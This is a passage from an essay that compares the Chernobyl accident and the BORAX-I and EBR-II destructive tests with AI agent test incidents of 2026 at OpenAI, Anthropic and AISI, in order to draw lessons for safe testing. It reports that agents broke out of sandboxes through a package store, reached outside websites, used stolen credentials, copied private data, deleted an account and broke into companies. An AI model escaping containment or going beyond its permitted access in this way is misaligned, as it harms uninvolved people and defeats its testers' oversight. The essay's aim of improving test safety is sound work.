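| Emergency cooling disconnected | A violation, but not a cause of the explosion | Allowed with the chief engineer's approval; no effect on the accident, but a sign of poor attitudes to safety |
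| Automatic shutdown blocked for the case where both turbines stop | A violation; this shutdown would have saved the reactor | Required by the rules at low power; the shutdown might have destroyed the reactor about half a minute sooner |
| Protection against low water in the steam system | Disabled, in serious violation of procedure | Still working, at a lower water level; no effect on the accident |
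| Running below 700 MW | Forbidden | Not forbidden, though it should have been |

The protections that the operators switched off therefore seem to have mattered little. The emergency shutdown system, which mattered most, was on. The operators also left on the automatic shutdowns for high or fast-rising power, but these used the same rods as the emergency system and acted too late.

The commission believed that from about 00:30 any emergency shutdown might have damaged the core, though it wanted further studies to confirm this. If the commission was right, the reactor had been in danger for nearly an hour before the test began. An operator who lost confidence in the test at 01:20 and pressed the shutdown button might have caused the same explosion.

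### The test, the operators and the design

The reactor's design seems to have been the most important cause. If the control rods had worked properly, the same badly run test would probably have ended in an ordinary shutdown. The commission also described how the reactor could reach much the same state without a test. If a fault automatically cut its output from full power to 200 or 300 MW, xenon could use up the reserve of rods within about an hour, and a shutdown could then cause the same kind of accident.

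The operators were responsible for continuing the test after the power fell and for withdrawing so many control rods. The group concluded that this rod arrangement would have weakened the emergency shutdown even without the design flaw. But nobody had told the operators that the shutdown could speed up the reaction, so they could not have known how serious the risk was.

The electrical part of the test probably contributed least. The slowing pumps reduced the flow of water by 10% to 15%, and the commission thought a small movement of the rods could have compensated. The group was less certain. It thought the extra steam had probably contributed, and acknowledged that nobody knows exactly what started the final surge in power.

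Some people who supplied evidence had reasons to favour one explanation. In 1986 the Soviet experts did not tell the Vienna meeting about the rod flaw, and the group later wrote that this information would have changed its first account. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who supervised the test and went to prison for his part in the accident, also criticised the revised account. In Nuclear Engineering International he rejected the idea that high pump flow had made water boil at the bottom of the core. Dyatlov obviously wanted to clear the operators, but this dispute does not affect the evidence against the rods.

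### Tests that endangered a reactor on purpose

American engineers had been running far more drastic tests since the 1950s. In the summer of 1954, a team from Argonne National Laboratory studied a small reactor called BORAX-I in the Idaho desert. According to Dietrich's *Experimental Investigation of the Self-Limitation of Power During Reactivity Transients*, the team wanted to find out whether such a reactor could protect itself against a sudden increase in the chain reaction.

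Boiling had the opposite effect in BORAX-I because the water slowed the neutrons as well as cooling the fuel. When some of the water turned to steam, the reaction lost the slow neutrons it needed and died down. After the reactor had safely shut itself down in several trials, the team decided to destroy it by ejecting a control rod. The American Nuclear Society explains that this test would show whether steam could still halt the reaction as the core broke apart.

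The team got permission first. According to the Idaho National Laboratory (2024), they calculated how much radioactive material might escape and consulted radiation specialists and meteorologists. Walter Zinn, who led the test, told the US Atomic Energy Commission that in the worst case they would have to close the immediate site for some weeks. On July 21 the meteorologist called off the test because the wind was blowing the wrong way. The next day the team destroyed the reactor, watching from a control trailer as the explosion threw out debris.

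The reactor stood in a tank partly below ground, with earth piled ten feet thick against it. Before later destructive tests at another Idaho reactor, engineers published a separate safety analysis, *SPERT I Destructive Test Program Safety Analysis Report* (Spano and Miller, 1962).

Experimental Breeder Reactor II (EBR-II), also in Idaho and cooled by liquid sodium, is a closer comparison with Chernobyl. On April 3, 1986, 23 days before the Chernobyl accident, its operators prevented it from shutting down automatically and then stopped the flow of coolant while it ran at full power. In a second test, also from full power, they cut off the system that carried the reactor's heat away. Planchon, Golden and colleagues (1988) describe the tests in *Results and Implications of the Experimental Breeder Reactor II Inherent Safety Demonstration* as a loss of flow and a loss of heat sink without "scram",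 the engineers' word for an emergency shutdown.

Both times the reactor shut itself down without damage. The core expanded as it heated up, which let more neutrons escape and slowed the reaction. In the first test the temperature peaked after about 90 seconds and then fell. About 60 visitors watched the tests, according to *Demonstration of passive safety features in EBR-II*.

### What made the difference

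Switching off a protection can't by itself explain the disaster, since the operators of EBR-II disabled a more important one than any that the Chernobyl staff disabled. Using a working reactor can't explain it either, because EBR-II also produced electricity. The EBR-II tests were only loosely comparable to the accident, because at Chernobyl the power surged while the pumps were still moving water. The Idaho National Laboratory nevertheless describes the tests as simulating the failures that led to the Chernobyl meltdown.

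The EBR-II engineers were studying the reactor itself, so their plan focused on its safety, whereas the Chernobyl engineers planned a turbine test and treated the reactor as a source of steam.

By April 1986, the EBR-II engineers also had good evidence that thermal expansion would shut down the reactor without the shutdown system. Argonne National Laboratory's *EBR-II Transient Test Database* covers more than 80 tests between 1984 and 1987. In May 1985 the engineers had stopped the coolant at reduced power, to keep temperatures well below the point where the fuel could damage its metal casing. *Loss-of-flow-without-scram tests in Experimental Breeder Reactor-II* reports good agreement between the measurements and the engineers' predictions.

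Starting at low power was a cautious choice at EBR-II, but the Chernobyl reactor was most dangerous at low power. Someone who knew only that the operators had reduced the power might have thought they were making the test safer. A gradual approach therefore works only if the tester knows which conditions are mild.

The BORAX-I team relied less on a correct forecast because they expected to lose the reactor and arranged the site so that its destruction would do little harm to others. The Chernobyl staff had no tested forecast and were working at a site where an explosion was unacceptable.

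Research reactors are not always safe. The advisory group listed three that had already suffered damaging power surges, including one that an operator destroyed by pulling a control rod out too far. BORAX-I and EBR-II are good examples of how to plan a dangerous test, but they don't show how often such tests go well.

### Likenesses to the AI tests of 2026

The two cases are most alike in how earlier warnings were handled. Physicists discovered the rod flaw in late 1983 while starting up two new reactors, one at Ignalina in Lithuania and the other Chernobyl Unit 4. The chief designer told other plants about it and promised changes, but never made them. An accident at a Leningrad reactor in 1975 had already exposed related weaknesses, but the Chernobyl operators did not know what had caused it. OpenAI also had warnings, in May and June 2026, that its agents were misusing the package store.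 In both cases, some people in the organisation knew about the danger, but not everyone who needed to know was told. The Soviet failure is harder to excuse because the designers had more than two years to act, while OpenAI had weeks.

Even the repair the designers proposed would have been incomplete. They suggested that operators fully withdraw no more than 150 rods, but the commission calculated that this would still have allowed a reserve of only three to five rods, far below the existing minimum of 15. OpenAI's first repair was also incomplete, because many sandboxes still shared a store that was connected to the internet.

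Safety reviews also missed the main hazard in both cases. The Chernobyl test was treated as electrical work, so the people who understood the reactor did not review it. AISI relied on a judgment about internet access that it had made for weaker models. Anthropic and Irregular could each have checked their own part and found no mistake, just as an electrician might have found none in the turbine plan.

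Chernobyl is a weaker comparison for the protections that testers switched off than for those that remained. The emergency cooling switched off at Chernobyl would not have prevented the explosion, whereas the filters on Anthropic's released models would have stopped Anthropic's three main runs almost at once. For the protections that remained, the cases are more alike. The Chernobyl operators relied on a shutdown system that did not work in the state they had put the reactor in. OpenAI relied on a package store that its agents could break into, and Anthropic relied on a connection being closed when it was open. EBR-II suggests that testers can reasonably remove one protection if they have checked that another will work without it.

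At Chernobyl, people departed from the test plan, whereas in the AI incidents the agents usually departed from it while staff ran the tests much as they had intended. The nearest equivalent to the decision to continue at 200 MW is OpenAI's restart on July 7, two days after staff discovered that someone had taken over the package store. The advisory group recommended that when a reactor test can't go as planned, staff should stop and evaluate any change through a process prepared in advance, and that advice would have applied to the restart as well.

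Stopping worked much better in the AI tests than at Chernobyl. AISI ended all its runs within about an hour, and ending them did not make the harm worse. OpenAI needed days, and a software fault kept one of Anthropic's agents from ending its own task. Chernobyl's emergency button would probably have worked well enough when the preparations began, which is a reason to test the means of stopping under the worst conditions that might arise.

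Neither the people living near Chernobyl nor the organisations that AI agents broke into had agreed to take part in a test. The Chernobyl operators had not knowingly accepted the risk either, because nobody had told them about the danger posed by the control rods. BORAX-I was better in this respect because its team chose a remote site and consulted a meteorologist to wait for a favourable wind, but these precautions did not amount to asking the people who lived downwind for their consent.

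### Where the comparison fails

The harm at Chernobyl was far greater. INSAG-1 reports 31 deaths among plant and emergency workers, 203 people with acute radiation sickness and 135,000 evacuated. These early figures leave out later cancers. In the AI incidents, agents copied private data, used other people's credentials, deleted an account and wasted volunteers' time, but nobody is known to have been injured. Contaminated land may also remain unusable for decades, far longer than the minutes a company needs to replace a stolen password.

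This difference affects how much risk is acceptable. Information about a turbine does not justify even a very small chance of destroying a power reactor. A similar chance that an agent will open an unwanted account on a website may be acceptable if the tester is watching and can correct the mistake. But developers run agents thousands of times, and an agent's mistakes, unlike the explosion at Chernobyl, can go unnoticed for months. Two companies that Claude had broken into learned of it only when Anthropic told them.

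A reactor also does not look for ways around its controls. The dangerous state at Chernobyl followed from physical laws, and engineers could have worked out the risk beforehand, although suitable computer models of the whole core had only just become available. Once they understood the flaw, they could correct it without the reactor developing a different one in response. They raised the minimum reserve from 15 rods to 30, added permanent absorbers to the cores and installed a shutdown system that took 2.5 seconds instead of 18.

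An agent that meets a barrier may try something else. Within about a day of OpenAI replacing its package store and resuming testing, an agent reached an outside website through the new store. The gradual method used at EBR-II is therefore less reliable for AI. An agent that behaves well for 100 actions may behave differently after 1,000, and the next model may find a route that the last one missed. Forecasts from earlier tests are still useful, but they are weaker evidence than the EBR-II measurements.

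BORAX-I is probably a better example than Chernobyl for testing a strong and unfamiliar agent. If the test environment has no connection to anyone else's systems, the tester does not have to predict everything the agent will try. Isolation is harder to judge in a sandbox, which can have a hidden connection, than across half a mile of empty desert. But testers can still take the same approach, assuming that the test will go wrong and limiting the damage to the people who chose to run it.

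Software is also easy to copy, which gives AI testers an advantage the Chernobyl engineers lacked. A spare full-size reactor would have cost about as much as the original, so some questions about a working plant could be answered only on that plant. Engineers could afford to destroy the BORAX-I reactor because it was small. If an agent wrecks a network of simulated machines, the tester can restore it from a copy the same afternoon.

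AI testers therefore usually have a weaker excuse for using a live system. They can't copy the people who use the internet, and some questions depend on how those people react. But AISI's agents did not need to write to strangers to attack a simulated network. The Chernobyl test also exposed people to more risk than was necessary to answer its question, because the engineers needed the reactor only until they closed the steam valves.
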